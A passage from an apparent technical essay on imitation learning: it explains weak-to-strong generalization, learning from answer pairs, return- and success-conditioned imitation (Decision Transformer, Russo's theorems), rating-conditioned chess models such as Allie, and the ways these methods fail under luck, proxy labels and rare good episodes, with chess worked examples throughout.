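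The last term, the *misfit*, is how much the student still differs from its teacher after training. The student improves on its teacher by at least the misfit, so a student that copies its teacher perfectly is not guaranteed to improve.

For example, take two endgame positions that are mirror images, both drawn and so worth 0.5. The teacher doesn't account for the symmetry and values them at 0.8 and 0.4. The student must give mirror images the same value, so the closest it can get to the teacher is 0.6 for both. The teacher's mean squared error is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05, the student's is 0.01, and the misfit between student and teacher is 0.04, exactly the difference. The student's prior knowledge removes the inconsistency between the teacher's two values but not their average overestimate of 0.1, because overvaluing both positions equally doesn't violate the symmetry.

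The proof is geometric. Training finds the answers closest to the teacher's among all those the student could give. The theorem assumes that the truth is also among the student's possible answers, and that these answers form a *convex* set, meaning that a blend of any two is also in the set. The lines from the student's trained answers to the teacher's answers and to the truth then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit on artificial data, and that the misfit also predicted the gain well when the task was to estimate properties of molecules.

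A large misfit does not always mean that the student has improved on its teacher, though. When the more capable model taught the less capable one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The larger model is also not always the more capable one. With little pretraining data, the simpler network learned the more useful features, and the roles reversed again. The theorem is useful only if we have reason to believe that the student can represent the truth.

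The original result covers numerical predictions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended it to classification with cross-entropy, the penalty used in plain imitation. When the student's possible answers don't form a convex set, they blend several student models and accept an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives two limits. The teacher itself has to generalise well, and the student must not train for too long on the teacher's answers.

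### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

A weak answer can be more useful for training when it is paired with an even weaker one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) started with an 8-billion-parameter language model that averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to copy answers from weaker models lowered its score to 56.1. Training it instead to prefer each of those answers to a worse one raised its score to 64.5. This preference training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

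The copying run pulled the model towards the weak answers, while training on the comparison moved it in a direction of improvement that could take it past the better answer. In a toy experiment, Geng and colleagues counted the bold headings in a model's replies, which averaged 5.9 before training. Training the model to copy replies with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer three headings over two raised the average to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. The comparison favoured more headings without setting a limit.

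Their theory explains how two poor teachers can help a better student. Each model sorts random points into two classes by drawing a flat boundary, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. If they are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the student is about 80% accurate and the teachers about 60% and 53%. Either teacher alone could drag the student down. But training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one, and the difference between them points partly in the correct direction, by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The student can improve if

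$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times \text{overlap}$$

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. The left side here is 0.072. With many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the overlap is usually tiny. It can be large if the better teacher shares the student's mistakes and the worse one doesn't, in which case training may reinforce them. Training also has to stop before the student starts to fit the teachers' errors.

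In their largest test, Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They trained it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model, which averaged 57.5, over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which averaged 45.8. Its average rose to 63.4. Training the same starting model on its standard data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as a judge, gave 63.0.

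The averages make this look more surprising than it is. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the supposedly weak 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.1, while the student started at 31.2 and rose to 42.6, so some of that improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. School arithmetic gives a cleaner example, from a run with a different pair of teachers. Those teachers scored 75.7 and 44.4, both below the student's starting score of 76.0, and the student finished at 81.5.

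The gain was smaller when the preferred answers came from a model much weaker than the student. Pairing a very strong model's answers with those of slightly weaker models made the student worse, possibly because training also lowered the probability of answers better than the student's own.

Unlike selection or composition, this method requires knowing which of two answers is better. Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better, an assumption that matched GPT-4o's judgement 80.5% of the time. When they reversed the preferences in a smaller experiment, the student got worse. For chess, the players' ratings could provide a similar rough guide.

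## Conditional imitation asks the model for good play

A chess database usually records each game's winner and the players' ratings. Plain imitation and voting ignore this information. *Conditional imitation* attaches it to each game as a label. During training, the model receives the label along with the position and learns to predict the player's move. When the model plays, the user can set the label to a win or a high rating.

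Suppose the label records whether the player about to move went on to win. The model then learns to predict winners' moves after one label and losers' moves after the other. In a new game, the user can give the model the winner's label in every position, even though the result isn't known yet, and the model will choose moves as the winners did.

Bayes' rule shows what a perfect model learns from the labels. For a label *g*,

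$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \pi_{\text{pool}}(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for labels that give the return. The first factor is the pooled behaviour. The second is the probability of the label after action *a*, divided by its overall probability in that situation. If a move wins twice as often as the average move in the position, asking for a win doubles its probability. A move with average results keeps the same probability, and a move that nobody played stays at zero whatever the label.

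Conditional imitation can correct mistakes that voting makes worse. In the earlier trap example, 40% of players find the best move, 45% fall for the trap and 15% play something else. Suppose these choices win 55%, 20% and 40% of the time, respectively. Among the winners' moves, the best move makes up 59% and the trap 24%. A model conditioned on winning and sampled at a temperature near zero will always choose the best move, whereas without the label it would always choose the trap.

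Asking the model for a win can also bring out a good move that only a minority of players know. In an earlier example, one player in five chose the bishop sacrifice. If the sacrifice wins 90% of the time for amateurs and the two more popular moves each win 30%, it accounts for 43% of the winners' moves, more than either alternative.

In a position where players win 40% of their games, asking the model for a win can multiply a move's probability by at most 2.5, because no move wins more than 100% of the time. A brilliant move that one player in a hundred finds would still have a probability of at most 2.5%.

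### Keeping only the successes

If the label is just success or failure, we can get the same policy without showing the model any labels, by deleting the failures and using plain imitation on the rest. In the position where A's move wins 60% of the time and B's wins 20%, a record with 50 games of each move would contain 30 wins for A's move and 10 for B's. Deleting the 60 lost games leaves 40, and A's move appears in 30 of them, or 75%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure, since ½ × 60/40 = 75%.

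A program that samples from the remaining games therefore wins

$$0.75 \times 60\% + 0.25 \times 20\% = 50\%$$

of the time, up from 40% for plain imitation. This calculation changes only one move and assumes that the rest of the game goes as it did in the record.

With numerical returns, the equivalent of deleting the losses is keeping only the episodes with the highest returns. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this has nearly the same theoretical guarantees as asking a labelled model for a high return. In practice, keeping only the best tenth of the games discards useful data, since even a bad game can teach a model how the pieces move. A labelled model can learn from all the games, but it has to learn how people play at every level.

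### From upside-down reinforcement learning to Decision Transformer

Two research groups proposed return labels at about the same time. Ordinary reinforcement learning predicts rewards and uses the predictions to choose actions. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input. The model receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action. It trains on its own past behavior. Whatever it did between two moments is a correct demonstration of how to get the reward it received in that time. A run of 1,000 steps contains about half a million pairs of moments, and each pair provides a training example.

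Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, started from the same idea, that poor play is a perfect example of how to get a poor return. They tried labelling actions with either the return itself or the *advantage*, which is how much better an action turned out than the model predicted for that situation. In a test on fixed records from a half-trained program, the return label did about as well as plain imitation, while the advantage label beat the average of the record. One possible reason is that the return of a long episode is weak evidence about any one of its actions. The model also did better when the label was multiplied into each layer of the network, which made it hard to ignore, than when it was fed in as just another input.

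*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made the idea popular. Its model processes an episode as a sequence of steps, each consisting of the reward still to come, the situation and the action. It learns to predict the actions. To use it, we set a target return, let the model act, subtract any reward it receives from the target, and repeat until the episode ends.

The tests used three simulated robots that learn to run, hop or walk. The scores below are averages over the three, on a scale where 100 is an expert program's score.

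| Source of the record | Plain imitation | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One mediocre program | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Everything a program did while it learned to be mediocre | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| Half mediocre program, half expert | 58.7 | 100.8 |

The label made no difference when all the data came from one mediocre program, presumably because its episodes were too similar in quality for the model to learn what a better one looks like. It helped a great deal when the data mixed good and bad play. When half the data came from an expert, the model played about as well as the expert, as we would expect if the label picked out the expert's episodes.

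Filtering did about as well on these tasks. Training only on the best tenth of the data gave 62.5 on the first kind of record and 60.6 on the second. But when data was scarce, the labelled model had a clear advantage. On the video game Breakout, with 1% of the available record, it scored 267.5, while plain imitation scored 138.9 and imitation of the best tenth scored 28.5. (Here 100 is the score of a professional player.)

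The transformer itself may not matter much. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a much smaller network that also takes the desired return as input matches Decision Transformer on most of the robot tasks.

Chen and colleagues tested these methods on a game called Key-to-Door. The player must pick up a key in the first room, cross an empty second room, and reach a door in the third to earn a reward. The training episodes came from a player who moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. After training on 10,000 of these episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time, imitation of only the successful episodes 95.1%, and plain imitation 1.6%. With 1,000 episodes, about 31 of which would have been successes, the first two methods still reached about 70%.

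### How much can one round gain?

The random player in Key-to-Door improved thirtyfold, while our two chess players improved only from 40% to 50%. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves a formula for the gain that helps explain the difference.

Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the probability of eventual success if the player takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues as in the record. Let *V*(*s*) be its average over the actions in the record, which follow the policy $\pi_0$. By Bayes' rule, success conditioning plays each action with probability $\pi_0(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a)/V(s)$. If we follow this new policy, $\pi_+$, for one decision and then go back to the old one, the probability of success is the average of $Q^2$ divided by *V*. The relative gain is therefore

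$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/V - V}{V} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Q^2] - V^2}{V^2} = \left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of } Q}{V}\right)^2$$

The fraction in the last bracket is the *coefficient of variation* of the success rates, which measures how much they vary relative to their average. Russo calls its square the *action-influence*, because it is large when the choice of action strongly affects the outcome.

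A and B have success rates of 60% and 20%, with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The coefficient of variation is therefore 0.5. Its square is 0.25, which gives a relative gain of 25% and raises the average from 40% to 50%, as before.

In Russo's example, a slot machine has two arms that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A player who pulls each arm equally often wins 50% of the time. Among the winning pulls, 50.5% were on the better arm, so a model that copies them wins 50.005% of the time. The gain is 0.005 percentage points, or 1% of what the player could gain by always pulling the better arm. Enough data would make it easy to tell which arm is better, but a model trained by success conditioning would still pull the worse arm 49.5% of the time.

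Most chess moves are more like the two arms than like the moves of A and B. If the reasonable moves in a position win between 48% and 52% of the time, imitating only the winners' moves there raises the win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. As with voting, the large gains come from positions where some players make a game-losing mistake and others don't.

The formula covers a single decision. Russo proves that if the model also follows the new policy for the rest of the episode, the relative gain from any situation is at least the action-influence there, and can be much larger. If every action has a fixed effect, the outcome depends only on what the player does, so a perfect model that copies the actions in successful episodes reproduces those episodes exactly and always succeeds. This is why a model can learn so well from a random player in a game like Key-to-Door. In chess,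 the player doesn't control the opponent's replies, so copying a winner's moves doesn't reproduce the win.

### A cautious kind of optimisation

Success conditioning never estimates which action is best, but Russo shows that it exactly solves an optimisation problem. Many reinforcement learning methods look for the policy that improves performance most while staying within a certain distance of the old one, called the *trust region*. Their estimates of what is good come from the old policy's experience, and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. Success conditioning solves

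$$\max_\pi \sum_s d_0(s)\, A(s,\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\, \chi^2\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big) \le \sum_s d_+(s)\, I(s)$$

Here *A*(*s*, π) is the gain in the probability of success from using π for one decision, and *I*(*s*) is the action-influence. The weights $d_0(s)$ and $d_+(s)$ are how often situation *s* comes up in an average episode and in an average successful one. The distance is the *chi-squared divergence*,

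$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)} - 1\right)^2$$

Moves A and B both start with probability ½ and end at 0.75 and 0.25, respectively, so the divergence is ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.25. The relative gain and the action-influence are also 0.25, and Russo proves that the three quantities are equal in every situation.

In standard trust-region methods, the user sets how far the policy may move. Here the limit depends on the data, and it is strict for rare actions. With a chi-squared limit of 0.25, a move that players choose 1% of the time can rise to about 6%. The same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another common measure of distance, would let it rise to about 14%. However, a policy can drop bad actions with only a small chi-squared divergence if the good ones were already common.

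The equality also lets us check, without playing new games, whether the new policy has gained much. We can measure how far it has moved from the old policy by comparing the two policies' probabilities in the successful episodes we already have. If they are almost the same, one round has gained very little.

These results are for a perfect model with unlimited data, and they need two adjustments for a record of chess games. The first is for draws, which are neither successes nor failures. Russo handles intermediate returns by labelling each episode a success with a probability equal to its return. In chess, where a draw scores half a point, that means keeping each drawn game with probability one half. Maximising the success rate is then the same as maximising the average score.

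The other adjustment is for records with several demonstrators. A's moves may win more often partly because A plays the rest of the game better, and a learner that copies one of those moves may follow it up badly. Russo notes that with a mixture of demonstrators, the situation has to include the history of the episode. A model that takes the whole game as input can often infer from the earlier moves that it is continuing a game in A's style, and keep playing like A.

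Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, found that labelling each episode with the outcome it reached, and then imitating the relabelled episodes, does not always improve a policy. This older result seems to contradict the guarantee of improvement, but the theorem covers the case of a single goal, and Russo reports that they did find an improvement in that case.

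### Repeating the process

Conditioning on wins a second time does nothing if we use the same games, because the losses are already gone. To improve further, the new policy has to play its own games. In the example, a policy that plays A's move 75% of the time wins 50% of its games, and A's move appears in 90% of those wins. Copying the wins raises the win rate to 56%, and another round of playing and copying raises it to about 58.6%. Each round triples the odds of A's move, because it wins three times as often as B's, so the win rate approaches A's 60%.

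It takes five rounds to reach a policy that plays A's move at least 99% of the time. For the slot machine, it takes about 230 rounds because each round improves the odds by only 2%. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) studies how fast repeated rounds converge, including for a single decision.

In practice, the process can also get stuck. Each round uses a limited number of games, and if a good but rare move does not appear in any of the wins, later rounds will never try it again. Russo points out that nothing in the method forces the policy to explore.

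When the policy collects new episodes after every small training step, repeated success conditioning becomes REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Russo proves that their updates differ only in step size. Taking larger steps on older data is no longer REINFORCE, but it still moves the model towards the same improved policy and doesn't require playing new games.

### Language models that learn from their own successes

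Developers of language models use the same method under other names. In STaR (2022), a model writes out its reasoning on problems with known answers, then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. In *rejection sampling*, the model writes several answers to each request, a scoring program picks the best, and the model trains on those. Russo calls this a core part of how developers now train language models after pretraining, and adds that DeepSeek-R1 uses it to stabilise reinforcement learning. The model is its own demonstrator here, and a very inconsistent one, since it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next.

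Writing an answer is also a task where each action has a fixed effect, because the chosen word is added to the text. So a perfectly conditioned model would solve every problem that the original model ever solves by chance. No real model does this, because it would have to identify after each word which continuations lead to a right answer.

Russo gives a bound that shows how demanding this is. Let Δ be the model's prediction loss on successful answers minus the lowest possible loss, added up over the whole answer. When actions have fixed effects, the model's success rate is within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the perfect model's. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 10 percentage points therefore requires a Δ of at most 0.02. For a 500-word answer, that is an average excess of 0.00004 per word, compared with a loss of 0.69 for predicting a fair coin toss. Real models may do much better than this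 worst case, but the bound guarantees little for long answers.

Developers can also add labels during pretraining. They can use a model of human preferences to mark each passage of the training text as good or bad, and later put the "good" mark in front of every request. The language model still learns facts and grammar from the bad passages, which it couldn't do if the developers deleted them.

### What each label guarantees

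How good a result we can guarantee depends on what the label means. In the example of A and B, a model that copies perfectly has the following guarantees.

| Request | Guarantee | Win rate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No label | The pooled behaviour | 40% |
| A win | At least as good as the pooled behaviour | 50% |
| Played by A | The same as A | 60% |
| Played by A, and a win | At least as good as A | 60% or more |
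| A label outside the record | None | Unknown |

Conditioning on a win improves on the pooled behaviour, but a single round may leave the learner well below the best demonstrator. Conditioning on A's identity gives a 60% win rate in one round, because the model copies A. This is the strongest guarantee an ordinary label can give, but it requires the label to be reliable. If one in five of the games labelled as A's were really B's, the learner would win only 52% of the time.

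Asking for a win can sometimes take the learner past its best demonstrator, which asking for that demonstrator by label cannot do. Suppose A and B are one inconsistent player who chooses each of their moves half the time and so wins 40% of games. A learner that copies only the winning games then wins 50%, more than the only demonstrator in the record. The same is true of two players who are both inconsistent in this way.

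When demonstrators differ in strength, a learner that copies the wins must first make up for the weaker demonstrators. At a single decision, it exceeds the best demonstrator only if the action-influence is larger than that demonstrator's lead over the average. A's lead is 50%, since its 60 is one and a half times the average of 40. The action-influence is only 25%, so the learner does not exceed A.

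The guarantee for imitating A's winning games comes from applying Russo's theorem to A's games alone. If A is inconsistent and some of A's choices work better than others, the learner will beat A. But the learner has fewer games to learn from, so copying errors may cancel the gain.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a much stronger guarantee for a special case. A perfect model plays optimally if every action has a fixed effect, the best possible return has some chance of appearing in the record from every starting situation, and the user asks for exactly that return. The second condition means that someone must have played a perfect episode, even if only by luck. They conclude that return conditioning is limited by the best episodes in the record, unlike dynamic programming, which can work out a better plan from the separate steps.

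### Asking for more than the record contains

If the model is asked for a return that nobody in the record achieved, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because both probabilities in the second factor are zero. What the model does then depends on how its network generalises, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that training does not constrain this. Schmidhuber suggested asking for, among other things, twice the highest reward so far, but in a setting where the program could try things and learn from the results. A model trained on a fixed record has no such way to correct its mistakes.

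Asking for a higher return than any in the data occasionally works. Chen and colleagues found that the return they requested and the return they got were highly correlated on every task, and that on the video game Seaquest the model could exceed the highest return in its data. Its normalised score on Seaquest was only 2.5, on a scale where a professional gets 100. Kumar and colleagues wrote that their policies might sometimes generalise to higher returns and sometimes not.

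*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats requests for returns outside the data as a reliability problem. A simple solution is to replace any request that is too high with a value close to the highest return in the data. This makes the model safer to use but prevents it from improving beyond that level. The paper instead proposes a training method that encourages the model to stay close to the data when the request is too high, without forbidding it to go further. With this method, requesting an expert's return worked at least as well on three datasets as the best request that could be found for the ordinary model.

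### Chess models that know the player's rating

Chess ratings are convenient labels because every game on Lichess has them. A rating describes a player's strength over many games, so it is closer to "played by A" than to "a win", though it covers a whole group of players. A perfect model given the label 1500 plays like the average of the players at that level, and a low temperature can then remove some of their scattered errors.

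The simplest way to use ratings is to train a separate model on each rating band. *ChessMimic* (Johnson, 2026) did this for 14 bands, from below 1000 to above 2200. Each model has about 9 million parameters and takes the board position as input. All started as copies of one model trained on players rated 1800 to 1900 and were then trained further on their own band, so differences between them come from the games in that last stage.

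In a 1,000-game match, the model for the 2000 band was about 650 rating points stronger than the model for the 1200 band. The players they copied were 800 points apart, although Johnson warns that ratings from a match between two programs aren't comparable with Lichess ratings. The match shows that choosing better demonstrators produces a better player, but not whether either model is stronger than the players in its own band.

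Johnson also gave all the models the same 74,424 chess puzzles. The model for players below 1000 found the right first move in 52.6% of them, and accuracy rose with every band to 76.5% for players above 2200. Maia-2, a single model that receives the rating as an input, improved only from 63.7% at the lowest setting to 66.1%, and its accuracy was almost flat above 1500. Johnson attributes the plateau to Maia-2 replacing very low and very high ratings with the nearest value in its trained range. Giving a model a high rating as input helps only if the model has learned to play differently at that rating.

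The most demanding test used Allie, a chess model from *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025). Allie trained on 91 million blitz games from Lichess, selected so that each rating level had roughly the same number, because otherwise weak players would have dominated the data. It receives both players' ratings before the first move. There are too few games at any exact rating to learn a separate label for each one, so the model learns one label for 500 and another for 3000, and blends the two for ratings in between. A rating of 2500 is 80% of the strong label and 20% of the weak one. This lets the model use what it learns about players rated 2490 when the user asks for 2500.

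Several versions of Allie then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version received its opponent's rating as its own label and sampled its moves at a temperature of 1. Another always received a label of 2500 and played its most probable move. Two more added a search of possible continuations before each move.

| Version | Strength against players rated about 1100 | Strength against players rated about 2500 |
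|---|---|---|
| Opponent's rating, sampled moves | 1134 | 2136 |
| Rating of 2500, most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Opponent's rating, fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Opponent's rating, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

The label worked almost perfectly against weak opponents. Allie played at 1134 when it imitated players rated 1100, but it fell more than 350 points short when it imitated players rated 2500. Maia did equally well against these stronger opponents, at 2138, although the strongest of its models had learned only from players rated below 2000. Having Allie always play its most probable move narrowed the gap to 240 points.

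The guarantee of matching the best labelled demonstrator therefore held at low ratings but failed at high ones. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes a perfect copy. Strong players are harder to copy because they calculate several moves ahead, whereas a model without search has to recognise the right move at once. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues report that Allie without search lost pieces in ways that strong players don't. They also found that doubling the model's size made it only slightly better at predicting human moves, so a larger network alone would probably not have made it match strong players.

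Besides the next move, Allie learned from the record to predict the result of the game, and it does so about as well as Stockfish's evaluations do. The search tries promising continuations and uses this prediction to favor moves that lead to positions with a better expected result. The adaptive version examines about 50 continuations for an average move and more when Allie predicts that a human would stop to think. This closed the gap with players rated 2500, although Allie learned only from games between people. The fixed version, which examines 50 continuations for every move, remained about 180 points short.

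## When conditional imitation fails

Conditional imitation copies whatever came before a good result, including moves that only worked because the opponent made a mistake. Suppose that in a set of amateur games, half the players set a crude trap in some opening and the other half play a sound move. Against amateurs, the trap wins 60% of the time and the sound move 45%. The trap then accounts for 57% of the winning moves, so a model that is conditioned on winning and plays its most probable move will always set the trap. But against stronger opponents who see through it, the trap might win only 10% of the time, while the sound move wins 30%. The model would then win 10% of its games, while plain imitation, which plays each move half the time, would win 20%.

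Russo's guarantee of improvement does not cover this case because it assumes that the learner faces the same environment that produced the record, and in chess the environment includes the opponent.

Luck can also mislead a learner even when the environment stays the same. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this with Connect Four, a game in which two players drop pieces into columns and try to line up four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that one time in five it fails to block the rightmost column. The learner moves first, so it always wins if it plays perfectly. It can also stack pieces in the rightmost column, hoping the opponent fails to block it. Half of the recorded games came from a near-perfect player and half from one who only stacked.

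If the near-perfect player almost always wins and the stacker wins one game in five, then one winning game in six comes from the stacker. A model that copied the data perfectly and was conditioned on winning would therefore stack in one game in six and lose most of those games. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, it would average about 0.73, compared with 1 for perfect play. The paper's figures for a trained Decision Transformer are inconsistent, with 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text. A simpler network scored 0.24.

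### How much chance the method tolerates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a bound on the damage that chance can do. Their Theorem 1 covers episodes of *H* steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a model that has learned perfectly from unlimited data. It makes three assumptions:

- From every starting situation, the requested return $f(s_1)$ occurs in the record with probability at least α.
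- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the reward and the next situation follow a fixed rule for the chosen action, except with probability at most ε.
- The request is consistent, meaning that it falls by the amount of each reward received, as in Decision Transformer.

The learner's expected return then falls short of the average request by at most

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

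The ratio ε/α matters most. If random deviations occur more often than the requested return, every case of that return in the data could be due to luck. In ten-step episodes with ε = 0.0001, the learner falls at most 0.12 short if one episode in ten reaches the requested return. If only one in 10,000 reaches it, the bound is about 100, which is useless because no episode can return more than 10.

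When ε is zero the shortfall disappears, so a perfect model conditioned on the best possible return plays optimally in a deterministic environment. Chess is far from deterministic for the learner, because the opponent's reply is a chance event. Even if the opponent chooses one reply 70% of the time, ε is 0.3.

The method can do very badly even when ε is small, as two one-step examples show. In the first, the players choose equally often between a safe action that always gives a reward of 1 − ε and a gamble that gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. With ε = 0.01, the safe action gives 0.99. Only the gamble gives exactly 1, so a model conditioned on a return of 1 always gambles and gets an average reward of 0.01. Conditioning on 0.99 would fix this, but the user would have to know to choose that value.

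In the second example, every reward is either 0 (failure) or 1 (success), so success is the best outcome a model can be conditioned on. The good action succeeds with probability 1 − ε, but the players choose it with probability only ε. The bad action succeeds with probability ε, and they choose it the rest of the time. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 episodes would contain, on average, 99 successes from each action. A model conditioned on success therefore picks each action half the time and earns an average reward of one half, while the best policy earns 0.99.

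Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) ran this second example in *Dichotomy of Control* with less extreme probabilities and 1,000 samples. Return conditioning and imitation of only the successes both produced policies with no preference between the two actions.

### Why this doesn't contradict Russo's proof

Russo proves that exact success conditioning never makes a policy worse than the pooled behaviour it learns from. The second example is consistent with this, since the players succeeded in 198 of 10,000 episodes, or about 2%, and a learner that succeeds half the time has improved on that 25-fold. The learner falls short only of the best policy, which Russo's guarantee does not cover.

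In the first example, the learner earns 0.01, down from the players' average of 0.5, because the success label, "a return of exactly 1", excludes every safe episode. That label is only a proxy for reward. Russo's theorem requires success to measure reward faithfully, so an episode that returns 0.99 has to count as a success with probability 0.99. With success labeled this way, the safe action would supply 99% of the successes and the learner would earn 0.98.

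Conditioning a chess model on winning also uses a proxy, because it treats draws as failures. Suppose the players split their choices equally between a safe move that always draws and a gamble that wins 5% of the time and otherwise loses. They average 0.275 points per game. A model conditioned on winning always gambles and averages 0.05. The faithful label instead counts each draw as a success with probability one half. A model conditioned on that label picks the safe move 91% of the time and averages 0.46.

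For a single decision, Russo gives an exact formula for the effect of a proxy:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the proxy}}{\text{gain with the faithful label}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I}{I}} \times \text{correlation}$$

Here *I* is the action-influence, which measures how much success rates vary between actions, and $\tilde I$ is the same quantity for the proxy. The correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two labels. A proxy can therefore beat the faithful label if it separates the actions more sharply and ranks them in mostly the same order. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, the square root is 1.02 but the correlation is −1, so a gain of 0.48 becomes a loss of 0.49.

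### Raising the threshold

One common proxy is a return threshold, which counts every episode above a certain return as a success. Russo illustrates its effects with a 100-armed slot machine. Ninety-nine of the arms pay 0.5 on average, with many payments close to 0 or 1. The other arm averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The recorded players pull every arm equally often.

The table shows what a perfect copy would do after one round of conditioning. For simplicity, all the ordinary arms have the same distribution, Beta(½, ½), which is in the middle of the range Russo uses.

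| What counts as success | Special arm's share of pulls | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (plain imitation) | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful label | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.508 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works well because the special arm passes it 92% of the time and an ordinary arm only 30%. But the special arm passes a threshold of 0.99 only 1.5% of the time, and an ordinary arm 6%, so a learner using that threshold avoids the best arm and does worse than plain imitation. To choose a good threshold, we need to know how noisy the rewards are, and a single return per episode doesn't show that.

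### Separating luck from choice

Paster and colleagues prove that a model can reliably achieve the result it is asked for only if the label carries no information about chance. Given the history of the episode and the latest action, knowing the label must not change the odds of what happens next. The label "a win" breaks this rule in their Connect Four game, because the opponent failed to block in every game the stacker won, although it normally fails only one time in five.

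Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the return with a label that meets this condition. One network sorts the episodes into groups, and another tries to predict from the group what the environment will do next. Training pushes the first network to form groups that help predict the player's actions but don't help the second network. ESPER then labels each episode with the average return of its group and trains a Decision Transformer on these labels. Ideally, all the stacker's games, won or lost, end up in one group with a label of about −0.6, so the Decision Transformer no longer copies them when asked for 1.

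ESPER averaged 0.99 in Connect Four. Paster and colleagues also tested it on a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. ESPER won 81% of the time, compared with 57% for the model with return labels and 70% for conservative Q-learning (CQL). CQL is an offline reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action and keeps its estimates low to avoid overrating actions with little data. More data did not help the model with return labels, which performed about the same with 5% of the 5 million recorded steps as with all of them. But ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its adversarial training is sensitive to the settings.

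Yang and colleagues object that two very different styles of play can have the same average return, and that a model using ESPER's labels would then blend them. Their method learns a richer description of each episode's future. This description must have no *mutual information* with the next reward or situation, given the history and the action. In other words, once the history and action are known, the description doesn't help predict the next reward or situation. Another network estimates the average return for each description. To play, the program samples many descriptions and follows the one with the highest estimate.

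In their example, one action gives a reward of 100 with a probability of 1%, and the other always gives 10. Conditioning on a reward of 100 selects the first action, which yields only 1 on average. Their method compares the averages and picks the second. They prove that the estimate for each description equals the reward the policy receives, provided that the networks are perfect and the constraint holds exactly. This guarantees accurate estimates but not an optimal policy.

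They also tested the method on FrozenLake, where a walker crosses a grid of ice and sometimes slips sideways. When many of the recorded actions were random, using return labels was hardly better than plain imitation, but the new method still performed reasonably well. They found a counterexample to an earlier version of the ESPER proof, which Paster and colleagues corrected by requiring the model to remember the whole episode.

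Neither method would fully solve the chess trap problem. Both average over the chance events in the record, so they would correctly value the trap at its 60% win rate against amateurs. To learn what works against stronger players, the model needs games against them, ideally with the opponent's rating as a second label. An amateur record contains few wins against stronger players.

### When good episodes are too rare

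Asking for a high return can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task that amounts to a choice between two rooms. In the good room, each correct action earns a reward of 1, but the demonstrators choose it 10% of the time. In the poor room, each correct action earns 0.5, and they choose it 50% of the time. In both rooms, rewards stop at the first mistake.

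A player earns 3 points by choosing three correct actions in a row in the good room (probability 0.001) or six in the poor room (about 0.016). Most players who earned 3 points therefore did so in the poor room, and a model conditioned on a score of 3 will usually choose that room. Only a target score above *H*/2, the maximum in the poor room over *H* steps, identifies the good room. To reach such a score, a player must choose the correct action more than *H*/2 times in a row, with a 10% chance each time. The dataset therefore needs on the order of $10^{H/2}$ episodes to include one, which is 10 billion for a task of 20 steps. A method that evaluates single steps would need far fewer, because one action in ten in the good room is correct.

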